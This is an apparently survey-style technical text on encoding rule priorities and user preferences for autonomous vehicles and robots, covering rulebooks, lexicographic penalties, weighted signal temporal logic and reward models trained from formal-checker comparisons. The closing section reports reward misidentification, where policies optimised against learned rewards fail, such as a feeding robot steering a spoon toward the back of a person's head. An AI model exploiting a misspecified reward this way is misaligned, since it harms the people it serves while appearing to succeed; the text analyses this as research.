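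Planning took 0.09 seconds on average on the road and about 0.105 at the intersection, with a maximum of 0.133. Trying every combination of six rules could take 64 separate optimisations. The method was fast and behaved sensibly in six scenarios, but the planner knew in advance how the other cars would move. The refinement can also stop at a local optimum, so the plan may not have the best rank available.

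### Rulebooks and the size of a violation

Ranking by pass/fail verdicts ignores how badly a trajectory breaks a rule. If run C had left its lane and run D had not, D would rank above C even though D came much closer to a person.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule is a function that gives a trajectory a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. The score could be the time spent above a speed limit, or the kinetic energy transferred to a person's body in a collision. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

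If the priorities put all the rules in a single line, they give a lexicographic order. Two trajectories are compared on the top rule first, and on the next rule only if their violations of the top rule are exactly equal. For the two original delivery rules, with the shortfalls in metres as violations, this order ranks E first among the violators, then C, D and F. Robustness could not separate E from F.

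Placing E above C is more debatable, since C reached the dock and came only 10 centimetres too close. Under a strict priority, even a millimetre would decide the ranking. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that a trajectory with violations of 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second ranks above one with 3.006 and 2, because the difference of 0.001 on the first rule makes the second irrelevant.

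A single score, such as a reward model's output, also cannot exactly represent a strict priority over continuous violations. Each possible violation of the top rule would need its own interval of scores to hold every possible violation of the second rule, and the number line cannot contain that many separate intervals. Fixed weights can easily reverse the priority when they multiply violations instead of verdicts. For example, weights of 4 and 2 give C a penalty of 0.4 and E a penalty of 7, which reverses their order. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses a cost function with an adjustable parameter that orders two choices correctly once the parameter is large enough, but with continuous violations the required size depends on the pair.

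Halder and colleagues avoid both problems by sorting violations into levels. In their example of passing a broken-down vehicle, collision has levels 0 and 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and leaving the lane 0 to 3. The penalty is

32 · collision + 4 · lack of progress + lane violation

The two lower rules can add at most 27 to the penalty, so they never outweigh a collision. A trajectory that passes the vehicle with a small lane violation gets a penalty of 5, one that stays in its lane but makes little progress gets 20, and one that collides gets 48. The penalty provably always matches the priority order of the levels. It can reverse the order of the exact violations, however, because two trajectories with slightly different progress may fall into the same level, and the lane rule then decides between them. A designer may want this, but the result depends on where the levels begin and end. In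 10,000 random test problems, finer levels brought the solution closer to the exact priority order.

### Leaving pairs unranked

The rules in a rulebook need not form a single line. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories:

- a stays in the lane and ends up blocked.
- b squeezes past inside the lane, too close to the obstacle.
- c crosses the lane boundary and leaves enough room.
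- d does the same as c by a longer path.

Getting past has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Clearance and lane keeping come in between, and neither has priority over the other. The rulebook then ranks b, c and d above a, and c above d, but does not rank b against c or d.

An unranked pair is different from a tie. Here b is unranked against both c and d, but c is better than d. Treating b as tied with both would force c and d to tie, so no single score can express this order. A designer can leave unranked pairs out of the training data, but a reward model fitted to the remaining pairs will still score b and c, and will usually rank them as a result.

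Censi and colleagues treat the gaps as choices left to the manufacturer. They prove that three changes preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority between two unordered rules, merging rules of equal rank (for instance into a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all the others. For example, ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best trajectory, while the opposite order makes c the best. A regulator could therefore fix the most important priorities and let manufacturers settle the rest, perhaps with weights learned from people.

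The method has to handle many rules. Censi and colleagues report about 15 in nuTonomy's production code and estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. One priority order may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark built on rulebooks, offers its priorities between groups of rules only as reference baselines, because different driving contexts call for different priorities.

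### Automata for preferences over temporal goals

Some preferences concern which goals a system achieves and in what order. In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) use the example of a robot bee that pollinates a garden. The owner most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. The owner least wants it to pollinate only daisies, only orchids or nothing. Pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or orchids and pollinating only tulips both fall in between, and the owner does not rank these two outcomes against each other.

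Each outcome is a formula in the finite-trace version of LTL. An algorithm turns each formula into a small automaton, then combines these into one automaton that runs them all on the same sequence of events. It ranks each state of the combined automaton by the most preferred formulas that hold there. To compare two trajectories, a checker runs both through the combined automaton and compares the ranks of their final states. The first trajectory can be better than the second, worse, equal or incomparable.

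Only the most preferred formulas that a trajectory satisfies count toward its rank. If the owner prefers visiting A to visiting B, a trajectory that visits both ranks equally with one that visits only A, whereas the weighted scheme would reward the extra visit. An owner who cares about the extra visit has to list "A and B" as a separate, more preferred goal.

*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* works in the opposite direction and infers both the goals and their order from labelled pairs. The labels say that one event sequence is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable. The algorithm has three steps:

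1. It groups sequences that the labels connect as equally good, and orders the groups by the "better" labels and their consequences.
2. It builds a tree with one state for every beginning of a sequence in the data, and gives a state the rank of its group where the data supply one.
3. It goes through the states and tries to merge each with an earlier one. It rejects a merge if this would force two states with different ranks together, now or further along the sequences.

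Deciding whether an automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method finds the smallest one quickly in every case. But the paper proves that the algorithm recovers the smallest automaton in polynomial time if the data are rich enough. The sequences must reach every state and use every transition, and the comparisons must distinguish states that behave differently and determine how all the sampled sequences compare with one another. The proof also assumes that every label is correct, because a single pair wrongly labeled "equally good" can merge two groups.

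The researchers tested this on the garden with computer-generated comparisons, using ten samples of each size. When they compared each sequence with a third of the others, the algorithm found the true automaton for one of the samples with 50 sequences, six with 200, but only three with 300 and nine with 700. When they compared each sequence with half of the others, it succeeded for nine of the samples with 200 sequences and all ten with 700. Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others takes at least 10,000 comparisons. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would need 8 to 14 hours and would have to answer every one correctly.

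### When no behaviour satisfies every rule

In Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, no task is infeasible, because a car that cannot avoid every bad outcome still has to do something. If the rules are ranked in a single order, the best available trajectory violates the top rule as little as possible, then the second as little as possible without further violating the first, and so on. If the rules are only partially ordered, the guarantee is only that no available trajectory is strictly better than the chosen one. Both guarantees depend on the planner finding such a trajectory.

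In one of their planning experiments, the car's choice of collision depended on the rulebook's priorities. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the optimal plan was to swerve into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook prioritised avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the optimal plan was to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after public debate.

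The guarantee weakens further when a policy's trajectories vary by chance and policies are compared by their average scores. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 preserve the rules' priority order when comparing two trajectories, but not when comparing two averages. A policy that always keeps its distance from people but always breaks the two lower rules averages 4 points. A policy that always satisfies the lower rules but comes too close to people in 30% of runs scores higher, averaging 5.8.

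Rahmani and colleagues compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of averaging a score. In one version of their method for the garden, they calculate three probabilities for each policy: that it achieves the best outcome, that it achieves the best outcome or "two kinds", and that it achieves the best outcome or "only tulips". They prove that a policy is non-dominated, meaning that no other policy is better under this comparison, if none of these probabilities can rise without another falling. Very different policies can be non-dominated, including one that achieves the best outcome half the time and the worst otherwise, and one that always pollinates two kinds of flower in the less preferred order.

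## Learning personal tastes without reversing a rule

Priorities determine which violation is worse, but people also have preferences among behaviours that break no rule. Some passengers want a car to brake early and gently before a stop sign, and others want to get there quickly. A reward model can learn these preferences from comparisons, but it can just as easily learn to favour rolling through the sign. Weighted STL prevents this by attaching positive numbers, called weights, to the operators of a formula. A learner adjusts the weights until the scores match a person's choices. This changes the size of a score but never its sign, so a behaviour that violates the formula cannot be scored as satisfying it.

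### Weights that leave the verdict alone

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, introduced the idea. Each part of an "and" or an "or" gets a weight, and so does each moment in the window of an "always" or an "eventually". Work on learning uses a simple version, which multiplies each score by its weight before taking the minimum or maximum. With r for the weighted score:

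- And: r(φ ∧ ψ) = min(w₁ · r(φ), w₂ · r(ψ))
- Or: r(φ ∨ ψ) = max(w₁ · r(φ), w₂ · r(ψ))
- Always: the minimum of w(t′) · r(φ, t′) over the moments t′ in the window
- Eventually: the maximum of w(t′) · r(φ, t′) over the same moments

"Until" carries two sets of weights, while predicates and "not" carry none. Setting every weight to 1 gives back ordinary robustness.

Weights on different moments express tastes about timing. If the weights decrease over the delivery rule's ten-second window, a robot that reaches the dock early scores higher than one that gets equally close later.

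The central theorem is that the weighted score always has the same sign as the unweighted one. Karagulle and colleagues prove it by the same kind of induction used to prove that robustness is sound. The only new step is that multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Mehdipour and colleagues state the theorem for any method of combining scores that gives a result with the right sign, including weighted averages.

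A trajectory with a positive score therefore outranks every trajectory with a negative score, whatever the weights. This ranking guarantee needs no training data, so it covers trajectories that nobody has recorded. No weights can reproduce a person's preference for a rolling stop over a full stop.

### Two weights on the delivery robot

The weight w₁ applies to the robot's distance to people, and w₂ applies to reaching the dock. Only the ratio of the weights affects the order, so w₂ is fixed at 1 in the table.

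| w₁/w₂ | A | B | C | D | E | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −3.5 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −3.5 | B, A, C, D, E |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −8.0 | −3.5 | B, A, C, E, D |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −4.0 | −32.0 | −3.5 | B, A, E, C, D |

D, the near-collision, scores −0.8w₁, and E, the harmless failure, scores −3.5w₂, so D ranks below E once w₁/w₂ exceeds 3.5/0.8, or 4.375. When the ratio is between 4.375 and 35, the violators rank C, E, D from best to worst, which is probably the order most people would want.

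But A and B swap places at a ratio of 3, so every ratio that puts D below E also puts B above A, even though B came closer to people. This happens because the score is the smaller of the two weighted margins, and a large w₁ inflates the margin to people until the margin at the dock sets the score. Raising the weight on distance to people therefore makes that distance matter less among compliant runs and more among violating ones. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues describe the same effect in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*. When two parts of an "and" have equal positive scores, the one with the smaller weight determines the result, and under a "not" it is the one with the larger weight. They conclude that the size of a weight is hard to interpret.

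Suppose a user compares only compliant runs and picks A over B because the robot gave people more room. The learner must choose a ratio below 3 to match that choice, and at any such ratio D outranks E. The user never compared D and E and would probably disagree with that ranking. The ranking guarantee still holds, since A and B stay above both. The mistake matters when no compliant run is available and a planner uses the score to choose among violations.

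Mehdipour and colleagues' own scoring avoids this conflict. It scales the weights of an "and" to add up to 1, then multiplies a violated part by its weight p and a satisfied part by 1 − p. Applied to the "and" in the delivery rule, it still puts D below E once the ratio exceeds 4.375, but it puts A above B at every ratio above one third. Among users who consider D worse than E, it can now fit those who like A best but not those who like B best, because one set of weights still determines both orders.

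Their paper also applies weights to a task that no trajectory can complete. A car has to reach a goal within seven steps, avoid a blocked area and stay in its lane. One path crosses the blocked area and another leaves the lane, and each scores −0.25 on the rule it breaks. With weighted averages, each path's total is −0.25 times the weight of the rule it breaks, so giving the blocked-area rule a larger weight than the lane rule makes leaving the lane the better choice.

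### Finding weights from a person's answers

Karagulle and colleagues' learning problem starts from a formula for the traffic rules and a list of pairs in which a person has marked the better trajectory. Both trajectories in each pair comply. The task is to find positive weights for which

r(preferred) > r(other) for every pair.

If no weights order every pair correctly, the learner looks for those that order the most pairs correctly. A stray preference for a violation then leaves one pair misordered, but the learner can still fit the others.

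The learner only needs to search weights between 0 and 1, because any solution can be rescaled to that range without changing the order of the scores. Starting with the innermost operators, the learner can divide each operator's weights by the largest of them and move that factor one level up. At the outermost level it can drop the factor, since multiplying all those weights by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number.

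The search is still difficult because the number of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Karagulle and colleagues tried a gradient method that used smooth substitutes for the minimum, the maximum and the count of correct pairs, and also tried drawing 1,000 sets of weights at random and keeping the best. For the stop sign rule, random sampling worked about as well as the gradient method and was much faster. For a more complex rule about pedestrian crossings, the gradient method was too slow to converge. Neither method guarantees the best weights. In a pilot study with eight participants, random sampling predicted held-out choices about as well as conventional preference learners. It predicted 77% correctly at the stop sign and 91% at the crossing.

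Participants answered 50 questions per scenario, which the researchers say could be overwhelming. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning* reduces the number by choosing each question based on earlier answers. The program samples a set of weightings and treats each as a possible description of the user, all equally likely at first. The Bradley–Terry formula, with the weighted score in place of a learned reward, gives the probability of each answer under each weighting. The program asks the question whose answer should, on average, narrow down the weightings most, then updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. It stops when one weighting reaches 99% probability or the questions run out.

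For simulated users whose true weights were in the sample, the median number of questions was 10, compared with about 25 when the program chose questions at random. The researchers then put 11 people in a driving simulator. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 compliant trajectories for each of two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing and overtaking, following prompts such as "aggressive" or "cautious". After at most 12 questions per scenario, the learned weights matched 94% of the answers used to fit them.

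They matched 79% of the answers to three further questions per scenario, and 86% where the program had reached its confidence threshold. The questions compared the top-ranked trajectory with the lowest, the median and a random one, so they test whether people prefer the top-ranked trajectory but provide little evidence about the order of the rest.

The paper also proves a minimum level of agreement. Suppose the model gives every possible answer a probability of at most u or at least 1 − u, and some weighting in the sample fits all the user's answers. The weighting that the program selects then fits at least this share of them:

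1 − log(1 − u) / log(u)

The human study used u = 0.36, for which the formula gives 56%, barely better than guessing. The evidence that the method captures tastes therefore comes from the experiments.

The ranking guarantee can also produce abrupt changes in rank. One participant's weights placed a trajectory fourth out of 17. Adding slight random noise to the recording made the trajectory violate the crossing rule and drop to last place. The researchers present this as a benefit, because the ranking responds to a loss of safety. But if the noise came from a sensor, the same drop would penalise a car that had followed the rule.

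### Solving for the best weights

Sampling can miss good weights, especially when a formula has many. An exact method has to handle products of unknowns, because the weights multiply between a predicate and the whole formula. If an "and" sits inside an "always", for example, the formula multiplies each margin by one weight for its part of the "and" and another for its point in time. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, remove these products by pruning the calculation and taking logarithms.

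Pruning uses the sign theorem to remove parts of the calculation that can't determine the result. If a trajectory satisfies the formula, these are the parts that score zero or below, because a positive minimum has no such scores among its inputs and a positive maximum doesn't depend on them. For a violating trajectory, pruning removes parts that score zero or above, by the same argument. Pruning removes the dock condition from run C and the distance condition from run E.

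All remaining scores for a trajectory now have the same sign, so the method can take logarithms of their absolute values. This turns the product w · r into the sum log w + log r. Logarithms preserve order, so each minimum and maximum still selects the same item, provided the two operations trade places for negative scores. With v₁ = log w₁ and v₂ = log w₂, the preference for E over D becomes

v₂ + log 3.5 < v₁ + log 0.8, or v₁ − v₂ > log 4.375

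which is linear in the unknowns. Yes-or-no variables record which item each minimum or maximum selects. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which solvers can prove that a solution is the best possible. The paper proves that neither step changes which weights are best. Given enough time, the solver therefore finds weights that reproduce as many of the person's choices as any weights can.

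A small navigation experiment tested whether the learned weights respond to changed preferences. A simulated robot had to visit one of two regions within 10 seconds and reach a third in the next 10, while staying in bounds and avoiding an unsafe area. The researchers generated ten trajectories from random weights and grouped them into five pairs. They learned weights from one set of preferences, from the same set with one preference reversed, and from the set with all five reversed. Planning with each set of weights gave a different path, so reversing a single preference was enough to change the robot's behaviour. In *4C*, Karagulle, Valdez Calderon and Ozay also aim to control a system with a learned formula, and they combine comparisons with driving demonstrations.

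A larger experiment used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula joined five conditions with "and": laps completed, starting position, gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The learner fitted its weights to the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024, then ranked the cars in the 2025 race. The table gives the percentage of pairs of cars each method ordered correctly. The random-sampling figures are averages over 1,000 repeats, with the best of 10,000 weightings kept each time.

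| Cars and formula | Sampling, training races | Sampling, 2025 race | Solver, training races | Solver, 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only, five conditions | 86.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars, five conditions | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| All cars, no lap-time condition | 81.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The solver fitted the training races better than sampling in every case, though it reached a four-hour limit, so its weights may not be the best possible. On the new race, it did about as well as sampling when only finishers were included. It did better with all cars and five conditions, but sampling results there varied by about 10 points, and one race is a small test. Without the lap-time condition, it overfitted badly. A better solver helps fit past choices, but predicting new ones also depends on having the right conditions in the formula.

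Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay also use the weights to infer which factors matter most for winning races. Starting position came out as most important among finishers, while lap times came first when the data included cars that had retired. These interpretations need care because a weight's role changes with the sign of the score.

### Which orders a formula can produce

Even the best weights can fit a person poorly if the formula cannot produce the order that the person wants. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study how serious this limit is in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. They call a formula rank-realizable over a set of d trajectories if, for each of the d! possible orders, some choice of weights produces that order without ties.

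Their main example is the formula x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0, with four signals that have (x, y) values of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The score is min(w₁x, w₂y). When w₁ is tiny compared with w₂, the signals rank by x. When w₁ is huge compared with w₂, they rank by y, which reverses the order. As w₁/w₂ grows, each pair of signals swaps places at most once. Four signals make six pairs, so the weights can produce at most seven of the 24 possible orders.

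The paper lists seven orders for these signals. The exact values give only six, because two pairs both swap when the weights are equal. Changing the first signal's y from 1/8 to 0.13 separates the two swaps and gives the seventh order.

Joining the formula to itself with "or" doesn't change its meaning, since "φ or φ" is true exactly when φ is. But the two copies can have different weights, which makes all 24 orders of the four signals possible. With suitable weights, x in one copy determines the score of one signal, y in that copy determines the score of another, and the second copy does the same for the remaining two. The learner can then change each score separately. Joining the formula to itself with "and" makes no new orders possible, because the minimum of the two copies is still the smaller of a multiple of x and a multiple of y.

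The same method works for the delivery robot. If one copy of its rule has the weights w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 1, the other has w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 20, and the larger score is used, the scores are 2 for A, 0.5 for B, −0.5 for C, −3.5 for E and −4 for D. This ranks A above B and E above D, which no single pair of weights could do, without changing the rule. However, the method has to learn two more weights from the same answers, and its scores are harder to explain to a user.

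Designers can also add conditions that every sensible trajectory meets. The simulator study added limits on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to give the learner more weights. Unlike a second copy, these limits become part of the rule, so a car that exceeds one ranks below every compliant car, even if the user prefers it.

When some trajectories comply and others do not, the sign theorem rules out most orders, so no formula can produce them all. The delivery robot has two compliant and three violating runs, so at most 2! · 3! = 12 of the 120 orders respect the rule. The original formula with weights w₁ and w₂ produces four of these 12, shown in the table above.

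Trying every order quickly becomes impractical, since 12 trajectories can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues instead look for weights that give all the trajectories the same score, with a different predicate or moment determining each score. Small changes to the weights can then raise or lower each score separately and so produce any order. A mixed-integer linear program can search for such weights. If it finds them, the formula is rank-realizable over the set. If it finds none, the formula might still produce every order in some other way.

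The program failed on 12 compliant trajectories for the navigation task described above. The researchers find this unsurprising, because several of the trajectories were nearly identical, and near-copies are hard to place at opposite ends of a ranking.

They also define a formula's rank-capacity, the size of the largest set over which it is rank-realizable. This resembles the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The navigation formula's rank-capacity is at least 45, the largest set size for which the solver returned an answer within an hour.

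The two navigation results are compatible because a high rank-capacity requires only one favourable set of signals. The 45 signals in that set do not have to obey the laws of motion, so perhaps no robot could produce them. A high rank-capacity therefore gives little assurance about the similar trajectories a real user would compare.

A formula's structure matters as well as its number of weights. For the rule "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0" at a single moment, the best lower bound the researchers found was 2. Joining the rule to itself with "or" left the bound at 2, while joining it with "and" raised it to 4. When the same rule had to hold always, over two or more moments, joining it to itself either way doubled the bound. The paper doesn't explain in general which rewrites help.

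Weights cannot express some tastes, however often a designer repeats the rule. Increasing a margin can never lower a weighted score, so a run with larger margins throughout never ranks below one with smaller margins. A user might like the delivery robot to pass at 1.5 metres but find a 3-metre detour irritating. Weights cannot capture this preference. An upper limit on the distance could, but it would turn part of the taste into a rule. Grover and colleagues object that weighted logics express preferences between parts of a formula rather than preferences about space. They instead build formulas from "fuzzy paths", which give a preferred position at each moment and an acceptable spread around it. A learner can estimate both from the average and variation of the paths people take.

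## Learning a reward from comparisons made by a formal checker

Weighted STL uses the formula as the scorer, which limits the preferences it can express. A neural network trained as a reward model is far less limited, and it can give the learner feedback at every step instead of one score per run. Some designs therefore keep the learned reward model and replace only the human judge with a formal checker. The checker ranks recorded behaviour, and the reward model is trained on the ranking.

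### Rewards from ranked demonstrations

An early version of this idea ranked demonstrations by their STL scores. In Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, a user clicked paths through small grids, some of them good and some running into obstacles. The user also supplied one hard rule, to avoid obstacles always, and two soft ones, to reach the goal and to do so quickly. The method turns these into a reward in four steps:

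1. It gives the three rules priorities of 3, 2 and 1, then converts these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with the softmax function, which exaggerates differences and makes the weights add up to 1.
2. It scores each demonstration by the weighted sum of its robustness on the rules.
3. It spreads the score over the states visited. In a good demonstration of length L, state number l gets l/L of the score, so the reward rises towards the goal. In a demonstration that breaks the hard rule, only the states where this happens get the score, as a penalty.
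4. It multiplies each demonstration's rewards by its rank and adds them up.

The paper states that a demonstration breaking a hard rule gets a negative score, but a weighted sum does not ensure this. For example, if robustness is −0.2 on the hard rule and 0.6 on each soft rule, the total is about +0.07, so the method would reward the states where the violation happened.

On a 5×5 grid, Puranic and colleagues recovered an accurate reward from three demonstrations, while a standard method that infers rewards from demonstrations alone needed 70, all of them optimal. On an 8×8 grid with holes in the ice, the numbers were 5 and 800. However, only their method received the rules, so much of the difference probably comes from that extra information. They did not prove that the resulting policies obey the rules. They write in a footnote that the ideal procedure would involve verification, "but we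 just empirically verify".

The 2021 method infers the reward once and never revises it. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) fit a neural network or another regression model to the inferred rewards, train a policy, and then refit the reward using the policy's own runs. Starting from five demonstrations per task, a simulated robot arm placed a cube correctly in 96 of 100 tests and opened a door in all 100, although two of the five door demonstrations had failed.

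### From automaton to reward model

Alinejad and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Automaton Feedback (RLAF), compares the learner's own runs and needs no demonstrations. A person supplies only a finite automaton and a way to score progress through it.

Suppose the delivery robot must first collect a parcel and then take it to the dock. The automaton needs three states: nothing done, parcel collected, and parcel delivered. At each step, the labelling function identifies which relevant facts hold, and the automaton moves to the next state when the robot completes the next subtask. The learner observes the pair (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the state of the automaton. The reward at a given spot in the corridor can therefore depend on whether the robot has the parcel.

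To label a pair of runs, the checker computes the score described earlier for each run, w_s times the number of subtasks completed in order minus w_d times the distance to the next subtask, and prefers the run with the higher score. RLAF also offers a second score, which uses a "teacher" trained on an easier version of the task. For each transition of the automaton, it averages the teacher's estimates of future reward when making that transition. A run's score is the sum of these averages. This can transfer knowledge from a small grid to a large one, but the teacher needs a numerical reward to learn from, so this method requires the reward design that RLAF sets out to avoid.

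The reward model assigns a number r̂ to every combination of s, q and action, and R̂(τ) is the discounted sum of these numbers over a run. Training minimises a margin loss:

loss = Σ max(0, m − (R̂(preferred) − R̂(other)))

With m = 1, a pair in which the preferred run leads by 0.3 adds 0.7 to the loss, while a lead of 1 or more adds nothing. The Bradley–Terry loss instead keeps falling as the lead grows, though by less and less.

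In the static version, a random policy generates the runs, the reward model trains on them once, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then optimises a policy for the fixed reward. In the dynamic version, each new policy generates fresh runs for the checker to label. Training alternates between the reward model and the policy until the policy's performance stabilises.

### Six tasks

All six tasks consist of subtasks that depend on one another.

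| Task | Setting | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Sword Quest | 5×5 grid | Gather wood, then stone, then iron, and go to the crafting table |
| Dungeon Quest | 7×7 grid | Use a key to get a sword from a chest, collect a shield, defeat a dragon |
| Blind Craftsman | 6×6 grid | Alternate between collecting wood and visiting a factory until three tools are ready, then go home |
| Building Bridge | 8×8 grid | Collect wood and iron in either order, then go to the factory |
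| Mountain Car Collection | 20 positions on hilly ground, limited energy | Collect three items in order and return to base |
| Warehouse Robotics | 12 state variables | Fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, pick up an item, deliver it |

Alinejad and colleagues compared RLAF with four ways of supplying a numerical reward. One was handwritten and gave +3 for a subtask in the right order, −1 for one out of order, +9 for finishing properly and −0.1 per step. The other three derived rewards from the automaton, for instance by giving +1 for each subtask completed.

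The paper reports most results as curves of reward against the number of steps taken. After enough training, the dynamic version learned most efficiently in two of the four grids. In the other two, both versions did at least as well as the baselines and often better. Both versions also beat every baseline on the mountain and warehouse tasks. The static version tended to learn faster at first, but the dynamic one overtook it later. In versions of the four grid tasks with continuous positions, both did better than the handwritten reward.

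The size of this advantage is hard to judge because the paper describes its baselines inconsistently. For the "reward machine", which rewards the learner for transitions of the automaton, the main text lists +1 for progress, while the appendix lists +5 and a further +10 at the end. Another baseline is supposed to reward moves towards completion, but its printed formula gives larger values to automaton states further from completion, which would penalise progress. This may only be a misprint. None of the baselines learns from human comparisons, so the experiments do not show whether a checker's labels train better policies than a person's.

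The paper's clearest results are for the teacher-based score in Dungeon Quest. Over 200 runs, the score correlated at 0.87 with the reward earned and had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of subtasks completed. According to the paper's cross-reference, this test used a combined score that already counts completed subtasks, which would explain part of the second correlation. In another test that avoids this problem, the researchers stopped 200 runs partway and let a trained policy continue 50 times from each stopping point. The policy completed the task 94% of the time from runs with above-median scores and 73% of the time from the rest, so the score does identify promising positions, at least in this grid.

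### What the near-optimality theorem assumes

RLAF comes with a theorem that the trained policy is nearly optimal for a "true objective" R*, a function that assigns a value to every run. It makes four assumptions:

1. Consistency: whenever the checker prefers one run to another, R* is higher for the preferred run by at least some fixed amount δ₀ > 0.
2. Expressivity: some reward on (s, q) and actions can reproduce the order that R* gives to the relevant runs.
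3. Correct training: with probability at least 1 − ζ, the learned total R̂(τ) is within ε_r of R*(τ) for most runs from the distribution that supplied the pairs.
4. Exploration: the learner tries every action in every pair (s, q) infinitely often.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − ζ, the trained policy's expected R* is at most ε_r + ε_t below the best possible value. The theorem's statement does not define ε_t, and its meaning becomes clear only in the proof.

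Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some orders over trajectories, no reward that depends only on the current step can reproduce the order. Letting the reward also depend on the automaton's state helps a great deal. For the subtask score, a suitable reward exists if the environment is deterministic and all runs have the same start and the same length T. If Φ(s, q) is the score of a run that ends in (s, q), the reward at each step is γΦ(next) − Φ(current). In the discounted sum, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), which ranks the runs in the order of their scores. If the lengths differ, the factor γᵀ can change the order.

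Correct training is the assumption that carries the theorem, and minimising the margin loss does not deliver it. Suppose a run of the delivery robot can complete no subtask, one or both, and compare two sets of values:

| | None | One | Both | Always completes one | Half the time both, otherwise none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objective R* | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Learned total R̂ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

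The last two columns give the average values of a cautious policy and a bold one. R* and R̂ rank the three outcomes identically, with gaps of at least 1 between consecutive outcomes, so both have zero loss when m = 1. More comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish them. However, the cautious policy has the higher average under R*, and the bold policy has the higher average under R̂. This can happen because a ranking determines only the order of the totals, while averages over chance outcomes also depend on the sizes of the gaps.

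*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves general results of this kind. Even with unlimited data, error-free comparisons reveal only an order, which is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Comparisons from a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more. If the errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the judge sees each pair many times, the frequency of each answer shows how far apart the two totals are. A checker gives the same answer every time, so its labels lack this information. Noisy labels have this advantage only if the errors follow that exact formula, which people's errors probably don't.

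The same table shows that R* need not match the specification. Suppose the rule requires both subtasks. The cautious policy never satisfies it and the bold one does so half the time, yet with R* values of 0, 3 and 4, the cautious policy is optimal under the theorem. Setting R* to 1 for satisfaction and 0 otherwise would fix this but violate the consistency assumption, because the checker ranks one completed subtask above none and R* would value them equally. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a policy that is optimal for the specification itself.

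### Off the sampled trajectories

Even if R̂ and R* are close on the sampled runs, they may differ on the runs that the optimised policy produces. In the static version, the samples come from a random policy, which will rarely complete a long chain of subtasks. The reward model is therefore trained mostly on early failures, yet the learner also relies on it for the later parts of the task.

An experiment with computer-generated labels shows how much damage such a mismatch can do. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) labelled the pairs using the known true rewards of three simulated robot tasks, so human error played no part. They fitted reward models to 52,326 pairs per task and optimised a policy for each model. For comparison, they trained policies on the true reward.

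| Task | Pairs ordered correctly in test | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the failing policy trained on it a higher total than the successful policy, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, almost all the sampled runs approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, and the two are equivalent until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the reward keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. These labels came from a numerical reward rather than a logical formula, but fitting a reward to them poses the same problem.

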